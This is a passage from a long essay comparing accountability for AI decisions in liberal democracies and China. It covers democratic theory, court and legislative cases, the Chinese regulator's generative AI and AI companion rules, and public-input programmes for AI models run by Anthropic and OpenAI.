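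Customers also cannot consent for anyone else. Suppose an employer uses an AI model to sort job applications, and the model rejects a qualified applicant. She never chose the product and may not know that the employer used it, yet the developer counts the employer as a satisfied customer. Bell's complaint that voters decide matters for people outside the electorate applies even more strongly here, because customers decide only whether to buy. To claim the consent of such applicants, a developer would have to ask them about the screening itself and be prepared to change or stop it if they refused.

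## Contestable power: what liberal accountability requires and where it fails

When an AI model wrongly rejects a job applicant, a survey showing that employers are satisfied with the model cannot settle her grievance. She needs somebody who can make the employer or the developer explain the decision, and who can act if the explanation is bad. Liberal democracies try to provide this through competitive elections, independent courts, a free press, free association and legislatures that can check the executive. These institutions of liberal accountability often disappoint the people who rely on them, and a fair comparison with China has to take that into account.

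### What makes someone accountable

In 1085 William I of England ordered his landholders to account to him for what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the modern word to this exercise and observes that the relationship has since reversed, so that authorities now answer to citizens. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. It has three parts:

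- **Information.** The actor is under an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
- **Debate.** The forum can question the explanation.
- **Consequences.** The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may suffer for it.

Édith Cresson, a European commissioner in the 1990s, faced all three after allegations of nepotism. She had to answer to the European Court of Justice, which found in 2006 that she had shown favouritism but left her pension intact. Bovens still counts this as accountability, because the publicity wrecked her reputation and career. An ombudsman with no power to impose fines can also hold officials to account if parliament may act on the findings.

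Consultation does not meet this definition, since it comes before the decision and does not require the decision-maker to justify it to anyone afterwards. Bovens makes this point against the European Commission, which had offered wider participation as a way to improve its accountability. Openness isn't enough either, because a published document may never reach anyone with the standing to question it. An AI developer that publishes a long safety report becomes accountable only when somebody can question the report and impose consequences for a bad answer.

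A Chinese county official is accountable in Bovens's sense, because the forum can be a superior, and the prefecture can question the official and end their career. This accountability runs upward, as it did under William. Bovens's definition does not specify who the forum should be, and three theorists of democracy give different reasons for including people the ruler does not control.

### What the right to oppose adds

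*Polyarchy* (Dahl, 1971) separates the right to take part in politics from public contestation, the freedom to oppose the government openly. Dahl contrasts late eighteenth-century Britain, which had lively political competition but very few voters, with the Soviet Union, which gave all adults a vote but allowed almost no competition. A country can widen participation without contestation and become an "inclusive hegemony", a label that fits China, with its more than a billion voters. The right to vote is only one of Dahl's eight guarantees for a large democracy, which also include freedom to form organisations, alternative sources of information and the right of political leaders to compete for support.

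Dahl wants these guarantees because he thinks that without them a government will not keep responding to its citizens as equals. Chinese county governments reply to welfare claimants, which shows that a government can respond to some extent without facing opposition. This does not refute Dahl, because officials choose which subjects they respond to, and his standard does not allow a government to give a preference less weight because of its content.

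Philip Pettit is more concerned with what happens between elections. Pettit (2004), *Depoliticizing Democracy*, compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper whose articles politicians write. Citizens can reject or amend policies through courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, and they influence many policies they never challenge, because politicians anticipate what citizens will refuse. Elections are good at bringing forward policies that people want but worse at stopping those that serve only a selfish majority or a few well-placed insiders, so Pettit wants separate institutions, outside politicians' control, to stop them.

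In *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), Pettit's test of success is that people who lose should have reason to think the result was just tough luck. A family living beside the site of a new airport will be unhappy whatever the procedure, but it has lost a fair contest if the planners had to weigh its objection against everyone else's and a court could check that they did. If the minister simply preferred that site, the family was subject to the minister's will. Chinese officials who fear a protest also take residents' likely objections into account, but the residents have no power to reject the plan.

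Adam Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* defends competitive elections even if they produce neither good policy nor faithful representation, because they let rivals settle conflicts without killing each other. He argues that even a coin toss could do this. In an invented example that follows his reasoning, two parties divide 100 units of public money each term, with 60 going to the winner and 40 to the loser, and a fair coin decides who governs next. Over ten terms, the party that has just lost expects 40 now and an average of 50 in each of the other nine, or 490 in total. If it fights instead, with an even chance of taking everything for all ten terms, it expects 500 minus the cost of the war. It will therefore keep the peace if war would cost it more than 10.

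If the ruling party can never lose, the excluded party expects only 400, so it will keep the peace only if a war would cost it more than 100. A state with strong police can impose such a cost, which is one way to explain how a country can be peaceful without any change of government.

The rivals could instead agree on permanent rule by one of them with a guaranteed share for the other. Przeworski replies that no agreement can cover every future situation. The permanent ruler would decide whatever the agreement left out, and could use those decisions to grow strong enough to ignore the agreement. A company that publishes its principles but keeps the right to interpret them has the same freedom to decide what they leave open.

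Voting is better than tossing a coin because it also reveals how many people would resist, and where. Przeworski (2024) writes in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* that losers benefit because, while democracy lasts, "defeats are always temporary". Americans who hated the result of the 2000 presidential election could hope for a better one in 2004 and, when that went worse for them, in 2008.

### Three decisions that did not stand

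Ed Bridges believed that police cameras had scanned his face while he was shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest a few months later. He sued, lost, and appealed. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and later resumed scanning. Bridges had won limits on the technology, but not a ban, without persuading a majority of the public.

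Legislatures can act faster. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some legislators climbed the fence to get in, and all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

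Australia's "robodebt" scheme took years to undo. The government spread welfare recipients' annual income from tax records evenly across the year, compared it with what they had reported each fortnight, and demanded money back where the two differed. A student who worked only in the summer could therefore appear to have under-reported income during term. Cohen and Suzor list what it took to expose the scheme. A whistle-blower prompted the first press coverage, followed by social media campaigns, class action lawsuits, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for one such debt, and in 2020 it agreed to repay more than 700 million Australian dollars.

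Robodebt also shows why elections alone are not enough to hold a government accountable. Australians re-elected the responsible government in May 2019, while the scheme was still running. Hundreds of thousands of people had received unlawful debt demands, but most voters had not, and they were also weighing taxes, hospitals and climate policy. A mistreated minority has few votes, and each vote covers every issue at once, whereas a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation can focus on the mistreatment.

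### What it takes to challenge an AI company

Courts and regulators can already overrule an AI developer on some matters, but somebody has to notice a problem and bring it to them. Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for this. Dahl's *On Democracy* (2015) lists two of them, independent associations and alternative sources of information, among the institutions that a large democracy requires.

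People must first be able to organise. Most appeal procedures deal with one person's complaint about one output, so a rejected applicant may be able to contest her own result without learning whether the model rejected hundreds of others for the same bad reason. Class actions could combine these complaints, but they need an existing legal claim and often proof of concrete injury, and low damages deter lawyers. Campaigners who approach companies directly tend to depend on personal contacts or a public scandal, and companies listen more closely to groups that bring in revenue. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, can warn one another about bad requests through the review website Turkopticon, whose organisers also campaign for better conditions.

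Power must also be divided, both inside the company and around it. Cohen and Suzor borrow an example from drug manufacturing, where a production manager who wants to overrule a bad quality report needs the chief executive to sign the decision. The signature makes a named person responsible, though it does not prevent a reckless choice. At Uber, by contrast, the co-founder Travis Kalanick held super-voting shares, controlled three board seats and ran the company for eight years, until a run of scandals led the board to dilute his control. People who oversee a company's decisions also need protection from those they check. In 2022, much of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned over a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools, on which the company had not consulted them. The resignations attracted attention, but the board had no power to stop the plan.

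The last condition is information that the company does not control. Developers generally choose what to publish and can block researchers who collect their own data. Cohen and Suzor suggest auditors who sell the company no other services, public databases where anyone can report an incident, and a right to request company documents, like the right citizens have to request government documents. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a conditional right to data from online platforms.

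These conditions come from democratic theory, not from a comparison of companies that met them with companies that did not. Robodebt, the clearest success among Cohen and Suzor's examples, involved a government subject to a parliament and courts. Cohen and Suzor accept that dividing power slows decisions down, and developers who think they are in a race will object to that most of all.

### Where liberal accountability fails

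People with money can influence the institutions that are supposed to check power. In 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down important limits on corporate political spending in *Citizens United*. Democracy Paradox's *Pluralism and its Complications for Democracy* (2022) describes how the ruling extended free-speech rights to corporations and led many states to rewrite their own limits. Formally, contestation worked well, since a private group challenged a law and won. In 2025 investors and executives in the AI industry, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to a political group opposed to strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A translator who has lost her clients to a chatbot can vote in the same elections, but she cannot afford to make her views heard to the same extent.

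Przeworski defends elections but does not think they have dealt with economic inequality. He notes that about 100,000 schoolchildren in New York have no permanent home, and recalls overhearing a rich man there say that he owned fourteen houses. He takes this as evidence that representative institutions work badly. *Elections Nothing More Nothing Less*, a review of his book on elections in La Vie des idées, attributes the problem to a "vicious circle" in which wealth buys political power and political power protects wealth.

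**Capture** can happen even without large donations. Pettit (2004) applies an argument by the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a rule would save a million people $10 each and cost a hundred companies $50,000 each. The public would gain $10 million and the companies would lose $5 million, so the rule is worth having. But no one writes to a legislator over $10, while each company will hire a lobbyist. Cohen and Suzor expect a similar imbalance in the bodies that write technical standards for the EU's AI Act, where industry has long dominated and civil society groups lack money and technical staff.

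Politicians who must win the next election also neglect what comes after it. Pettit gives the example of Michael Dukakis, who ran for US president in 1988. As governor of Massachusetts, Dukakis had a relatively lenient prison policy and crime figures that compared well with other states', but one terrible crime by a prisoner on temporary release hurt his campaign more than the figures helped it. Many democracies have accepted the general point by moving control of interest rates from elected politicians to central banks. This resembles Daniel A. Bell's case for rule by the able, except that a parliament can change the central bank's mandate or take the decision back.

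**Deadlock** is the opposite problem from haste. Much of the US federal government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025 because Congress could not agree on funding and neither side could pass a bill without the other. Defenders of the Chinese system are right that a single ruling party rarely deadlocks like this. In AI policy, deadlock leaves the developers' own rules in force.

### Heard and overruled in three American places

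American agencies can also run consultations that look much like the Chinese ones. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents on government AI in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and meeting records, and compared the agencies' accounts of public input with what community groups had said. They found that the agencies recorded a lot of input but were seldom bound by any of it.

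Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a tool that scores families when someone reports suspected maltreatment to its child welfare hotline. The county's published FAQ calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings. The participants named in a later evaluation were caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents records the participation of a family whose data the tool uses. In separate research, some parents objected to treating signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child, but the county's records do not show that officials considered or rejected that objection. The ethical review focused mainly on whether the scores were accurate.

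Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition technology in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. After opponents had organised for years, the campaigner Tawana Petty told the council in September 2020 that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning. The council extended the contract, and one member explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool. In 2021 the city passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, with an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define.

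Pandey and Saxena call the common pattern a "legibility trap". An agency reports on participation in categories it chose beforehand, such as attendance, topics raised and concerns about data security. A demand not to use the system at all fits none of these categories, so it is left out of the report even if the officials are sincere. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons similarly criticises technical standards for leaving experts to discuss how to make a system fair while rarely letting the public decide whether to have it.

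Oakland partly escaped the trap. Residents had organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, and in 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission. Under a later ordinance, the city council must approve any new surveillance technology, and it may do so only after considering the commission's recommendation and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Four things set Oakland apart, according to Pandey and Saxena:

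1. The power to refuse was in law before any particular consultation began.
2. The reviewing body was independent of the police.
3. The police had to make the case for the technology, instead of residents having to make the case against it.
4. The police had to report every year on what they used.

In Allegheny the meetings were something the county produced. In Oakland the review was something the police had to get through.

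Oakland's commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents it had requested. The ordinance also requires the council only to consider the commission's advice, so only the elected council can issue a binding refusal. Oakland is therefore better evidence for ordinary legislatures than the study suggests.

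The rest of the study also calls for some caution. Two researchers judged what the documents left out. The three contrasting cases, all American, can show how the trap works but not how common it is. Detroit fits the theory least well, because an elected council heard Petty's argument before voting against it, and losing a vote is different from never having a chance. Pandey and Saxena answer that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference among others. That is a serious criticism of the debate, but it could be made of any council that disagreed with her.

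### What the loser can do next

Liberal systems sometimes consult people no better than the Chinese system does, since an American county can collect opinions, count them and carry on as before. The residents of Zeguo who chose their township's sewers had more influence over the result than Allegheny's parents had over the scoring tool. The systems differ more in what people can still do after a consultation has failed them.

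| Next step for a loser | In a liberal democracy | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Argue again in public | Against any official or policy | On many local matters, though censors remove calls for joint action |
| Organise others who lost | Generally without official permission | At the risk of detention if the authorities object |
| Go to court | Against a specific act and, in many countries, against the policy behind it | Against a specific act, but not a generally binding rule |
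| Go over the official's head | To elected representatives, ombudsmen and judges | To each higher level of government, as far as Beijing |
| Remove the leaders | At the next election | No procedure open to the public |

Chinese courts sometimes side with people who object to surveillance. Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a safari park that required facial recognition for entry, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his facial data and compensate him. But a Chinese citizen who objected to the police's own cameras could not ask a court for a ruling against police policy like the one Bridges won when he sued the police.

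The argument in Detroit continued after the council vote. Police had arrested a local man, Robert Williams, in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to security footage. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Petty's side did not get the ban it wanted, but the lawsuit led to a restriction that the council had not imposed.

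The comparison favours liberal systems less when people who lose a decision lack the money, energy or security to challenge it further. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning, and parents under investigation by a child welfare agency have good reason to avoid a public dispute with it. A right of appeal that takes three years and requires a lawyer is worth much less to them than to a company.

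Liberal accountability also weakens for people who lose every time. Przeworski argues that losers keep the peace because they might win the next contest, but a small minority that no party needs has little reason to expect that. Courts are supposed to protect such groups, but governments can fill them with allies. Przeworski worries more that voters may let a government they like dismantle the means of removing it, one seemingly reasonable measure at a time. South Korea's legislators succeeded partly because the soldiers in the building did not use force against them. A country that loses these protections moves towards the right-hand column of the table, and its citizens may not notice the loss until they need one of them.

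Some defeats are also permanent. A voter can wait four years for a different tax rate, but a family that wins its case after two years of separation does not get the two years back. Some of an AI developer's choices cannot be undone either. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, a court may later rule that it should not have done so, but other people will already have copies.

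## How China takes outside input on its AI rules

China issued binding rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, in 2023. Ministries have written most of its AI rules since then, usually led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC is the internet regulator and also the office of a Party commission headed by Xi Jinping. It normally publishes a draft, takes comments for about a month and then issues a final text. Regulators seldom publish the comments, but anyone can compare the draft with the final text.

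### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text followed on 10 July. The table compares two English translations, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

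| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to improve its truth and accuracy |
| Research | The rules name research and development as well as use | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the mainland public |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | For services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
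| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain the model, with no deadline, and report to regulators |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban, but developers may not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |

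The change on training data probably mattered most to developers. A large model learns from billions of pages of text, more than anyone can check, so a company that took the April wording literally could hardly have trained one lawfully. The fine mattered much less because it was capped at about $15,000, whereas regulators kept the power to order a suspension, which could close a large company's whole chatbot business.

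Users did less well. The final rules dropped the ban on profiling and the protection against addiction for adults, but kept everyone's right to complain to regulators. The political limits did not loosen. The draft and the final rules both ban content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, and the final rules also ban content that harms the nation's image.

A law firm commentary by Conventus Law (2023) describes the final version of the rules as friendlier to the AI sector. It is harder to establish who influenced the changes. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Zeng, 2023) uses the public statements of companies and legal experts as a guide to what they probably wrote to the regulator. Those groups had strong objections, and the text changed in the direction they wanted, but the dates suggest that they were not the only influence. Comments closed on 10 May, and the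 official order issuing the rules shows that the CAC approved them on 23 May, only 13 days later.

The CAC published the April draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final text, including the ministries for science and industry and the national planning agency. These agencies exist partly to help industry grow, so they could have pressed for softer rules without reading any public comments. Companies could also have taken their objections directly to them.

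### The rules on AI companions

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on "human-like interaction services", meaning chatbots that imitate a personality and engage the user emotionally. In its notice, the CAC invited comments by email or post until 25 January 2026 but did not commit to replying. The final rules, published on 10 April 2026 and in effect from 15 July, changed several clauses that outsiders had criticised.

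The draft would have barred developers from training models on users' conversations without each user's separate consent. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, nearly all Chinese consumer AI products train on conversations by default and let users opt out. Few people would opt in, so the clause would have cut off most of that data. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan called the clause "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely" in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*.

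Under the final rules, as translated by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), developers now need separate consent only for conversations that count as sensitive personal information. Chinese law puts health, religious belief and bank details in that category, and people discuss all of these with AI companions, so the remaining clause could still protect many users. But developers have to sort the sensitive conversations from the rest, and regulators will find it hard to check whether they do.

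Lawyers also had concerns about the draft's scope. Jia and Long (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, thought "emotional interaction" needed a clearer definition, and Geopolitechs asked whether an ordinary chatbot would qualify. The final rules cover only continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, office assistants, education and research, unless those services involve such interaction.

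The draft also required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user talked of suicide. Singer and Sheehan report that legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final rules instead require the company to step in with suitable help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Another provision in the draft let parents demand the deletion of a child's chat records. Geopolitechs criticized it with the example of a 16-year-old losing years of conversations with a companion that was their only outlet. The final text omits this power.

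The CAC and its partner agencies gave way on training data but made other parts of the rules stricter. The draft allowed companion services for minors if a guardian agreed. The final rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18, even with a guardian's consent. They also add fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. These are the highest fines a ministry may set without a specific law behind it, under limits that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2021.

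### Companies, experts and everyone else

Companies seem to have the most influence over clauses that affect the cost of building models. They know things the regulator does not, such as how training works, and the government wants them to keep up with American rivals. Singer and Sheehan see a three-year trend towards easier compliance for this reason. Companies had much less success with rules on children, whose use of video games and phones the state had limited before AI companions existed.

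Chinese experts have a more regular place in the process. Regulations often contain general demands, and a standards committee known as TC260 turns them into tests that a company can run. The committee's members include companies as well as academics, so both get a second chance to shape a rule after the public has lost its first. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by one member, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, for deciding when a conversation is emotional. It would count if at least two of these were true:

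- the model is actively recognising the user's emotions;
- what it recognises changes its answers;
- it replies in a structured, empathetic style.

A small change to such a test could bring millions of conversations under the rules or take them out.

Experts also explain the rules to the public. On the day the draft rules on AI companions appeared, Li Qiangzhi, of a government-linked research academy, published an official commentary on why China needed them. When the rules took effect, the state-run Economic Information Daily (2026) quoted a law school dean who called them an opportunity for the industry to improve. Independent criticism also appears. In a university journal, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the final rules define key terms poorly, leave it unclear which companies they bind, and identify vulnerable people too crudely. They propose adding a user's mental state to the tests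 for special protection. Their criticism of how the rules work is serious, but they do not address who should make the rules. This fits He and Warren's concept of authoritarian deliberation, in which officials are open to persuasion on subjects they have chosen.

The wider public's influence is the hardest to find. Some parents may have written to the CAC about virtual boyfriends, and this may have contributed to the ban for minors, but the ban also fits what the government already wanted. Adults who liked their companions did not obviously gain anything from the consultation. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom human-like agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the rules took effect. The rules do not ban companions for adults, so the companies apparently preferred removing a feature to risking a violation. A user who had built a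 character on Doubao can complain to ByteDance, which must respond but does not have to restore the character.

### What an objector can do once a rule is in force

A user who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to the company or report it to regulators. Someone who objects to the rules themselves has fewer options, because Chinese courts do not accept lawsuits against ministry rules. The Administrative Litigation Law lets people sue over a specific act, such as a fine or a suspension. In that lawsuit they can also ask the court to examine lower-ranking government documents the act was based on, but the law expressly excludes ministry rules.

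Judges must apply national laws but need only "refer to" ministry rules, so they can decline to use a rule that conflicts with a law. In 2012 the Supreme People's Court published, as a guide for other judges, a case in which a Suzhou court had cancelled the local salt bureau's penalty against a salt company. The company had lacked a permit that provincial rules required but national law did not. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a fine. If it won, it would not have to pay, but the rule would remain in force for everyone else.

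Few developers are likely to sue the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), because it also decides whether to accept their next model. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan in 2022 for breaking data laws, Didi announced that it sincerely accepted the decision.

Citizens and organisations can also ask the state to review a rule. Since late 2012, the national legislature has received more than 36,000 such requests, and its staff have prompted other bodies to amend or repeal more than 27,000 documents, according to Xinhua's report on a planned law on reviewing official documents (2026). These figures show that the system does correct mistakes, but they cannot be divided to get a success rate, since staff also find faulty documents themselves and one request may concern several documents.

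The State Council, not the legislature, reviews ministry rules. Someone who objects to the rules on AI companions must therefore ask the government to overrule its own departments. The legislature is studying a law that would join the separate review systems, which might make objecting easier. Whoever does the review, a person whose objection is rejected cannot appeal to an independent court.

A review request is most likely to succeed when the public is already angry. In 2003 Sun Zhigang, a young migrant, died from a beating in a Guangzhou detention centre, where police had taken him for not carrying a residence permit. Three legal scholars asked the legislature to review the regulation that allowed such detentions, and the State Council repealed it within weeks. The legislature never ruled on the request, so the scholars won without setting a precedent. One of them, Xu Zhiyong, later campaigned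 for wider political rights, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

### Still no general AI law

A national AI law would give objectors slightly more ways to contest AI rules. China now regulates AI through a series of ministry rules and lower-ranking documents, which Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI regulation (2026) traces from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to AI companions. A law would come from the national legislature, normally after several readings and a public consultation that could include the legislative contact points. It would also bind the ministries, so judges could compare their AI rules with a law written specifically for AI.

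Experts in China have offered draft AI laws for years and can argue for them in public, but they cannot make the leadership put one to a vote. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates a complete text that a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had ready in August 2023. The State Council listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, according to Geopolitechs (2025). MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported on 4 November that the planning agency had repeated the promise the day before, but that China still had no such law.

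### Developers that answer to the state

Chinese AI companies can influence the rules they work under, but they don't decide them. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first assess it and file it with the regulator. Legally this is a registration, not a licence, but in practice the company waits until officials accept the filing. The standards committee TC260 sets the detailed tests, which cover political content among other things. Its 2024 requirements called for acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. Foreign companies file too. Shanghai announced at least 38 newly registered services between June and early September 2026, including Apple's AI features, according to headlines on the business news site Yicai.

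The Party also has branches inside companies. Its rules require one wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's activities. The Party organisation decides major questions in state-owned companies, while in private companies its formal job is to see that the company follows the law and Party policy. This gives it influence over private companies but no right to run them.

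The state sometimes owns a small but useful share of a company. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1 per cent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance says the stake has no effect on its business outside China. The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee, but he sees the company's plans and they know he represents the state.

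These arrangements probably matter less than the state's power to stop a company's business. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, but other executives could also see the risk of speaking as Ma had.

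The comparison between an AI developer and the Communist Party therefore works only where developers set their own rules. Anthropic decides which values to write into Claude's constitution, but Alibaba has to train Qwen to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" whether or not its managers or customers agree. Anthropic could publicly dispute the White House's account of a security flaw in its models. Alibaba is more like the minor parties, which may advise on policy but must accept the Communist Party's authority to make it.

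This control has advantages for users. Chinese regulators check a chatbot before millions of people use it, and they can take it offline quickly. California relies more on lawsuits, and Singer and Sheehan point out that its 2025 law on companion chatbots lets people harmed by one sue for damages. A mother whose son has been harmed can take the company to court there even if no official is interested. In China she might bring an ordinary civil claim, but the rules on companion chatbots leave enforcement to officials. If they do nothing, she can complain to their superiors, but she cannot vote for a government that would act.

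Neither system has been running long enough to show which protects children better. Either way, a democracy could require a check before release without copying the Party's control, as many already do with medicines. The regulator would then have to defend its decisions in court and to an elected legislature.

### What China proposes abroad

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in the same city. Li warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. The plan favours the United Nations as the main forum and shared technical standards. It also favours help for developing countries that lack computing power and trained staff, which is attractive to governments that can't afford their own large models.

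Governments would hold the power in the proposed organisation. The plan welcomes companies, researchers and other groups into the discussion, but the members would be states, and China announced the organisation without voting rules or a procedure for overruling the host. In 2023 China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. That principle protects small states from large ones, but it does not protect citizens from their own governments. Someone who objected to a standard would have to persuade their government to raise it, which in China would mean persuading the Party.

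If each member of the organisation had an equal vote, smaller countries could outvote China on a question it cared about. The Party would then be accepting abroad a kind of contest that it forbids at home. If members instead decided by consensus, as many international bodies do, any member, including China, could block a decision it disliked.

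## Public-input programmes run by AI developers

Outside China, AI developers mostly decide for themselves how their models behave. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public to help them decide, although no law required it. They have published enough about these programmes for outsiders to trace some proposals from the questionnaire to the company's decision.

### Ninety-five ideas for Claude

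Anthropic has trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against written principles and learns to prefer the better one. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the method with principles written by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have excluded many people, since only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. People unfamiliar with AI can still be affected by it, for example if they lose a job because of an AI model's judgement.

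The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements. They classed as irrelevant a suggestion that an AI should report illegal activity. A constitution cannot give a model the means to do this, but Anthropic could have built a reporting system, so the researchers had also removed a real policy question.

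The researchers scored each statement to find principles that people with different outlooks shared. Software sorted the participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed, multiplied by the share of the second. If 86 per cent of each group agrees, the score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 60 per cent of the smaller group does, total support is still about 86 per cent, but the score is only 0.60.

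The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail. The score partly addresses a concern in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the principles most participants choose would govern everyone. But it protects only a minority large enough to shape one of the two groups. A few dozen people with unusual needs would have little effect on the score.

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly to make the two constitutions comparable and partly because they expected training to work better that way. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the 275 missed the cut-off.

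The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version emphasised impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and school mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

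These are encouraging results for a first attempt, although the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The company does not seem to have held a second public vote, and it invited criticism of Claude's much longer 2026 constitution but did not put it to a vote.

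### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering grants for outside experiments with democratic procedures, and it gave ten teams $100,000 each. One team recruited 500 Americans to consider how a chatbot should answer divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report, describes a "moral graph" of the values that participants considered wisest. The later paper *What are human values* (2024) reports that 89 per cent of participants thought the graph was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from women who had sought abortion advice themselves often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts.

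In January 2024 OpenAI created a Collective Alignment team to bring public input into its products, as OODA Loop reported. The team's best-documented work concerns the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the team recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec.

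One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this model was trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the document.

Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers turned it into proposed changes, some with the help of a reasoning model, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with them. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules. Summaries in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both describe one adopted change and two that OpenAI turned down or postponed:

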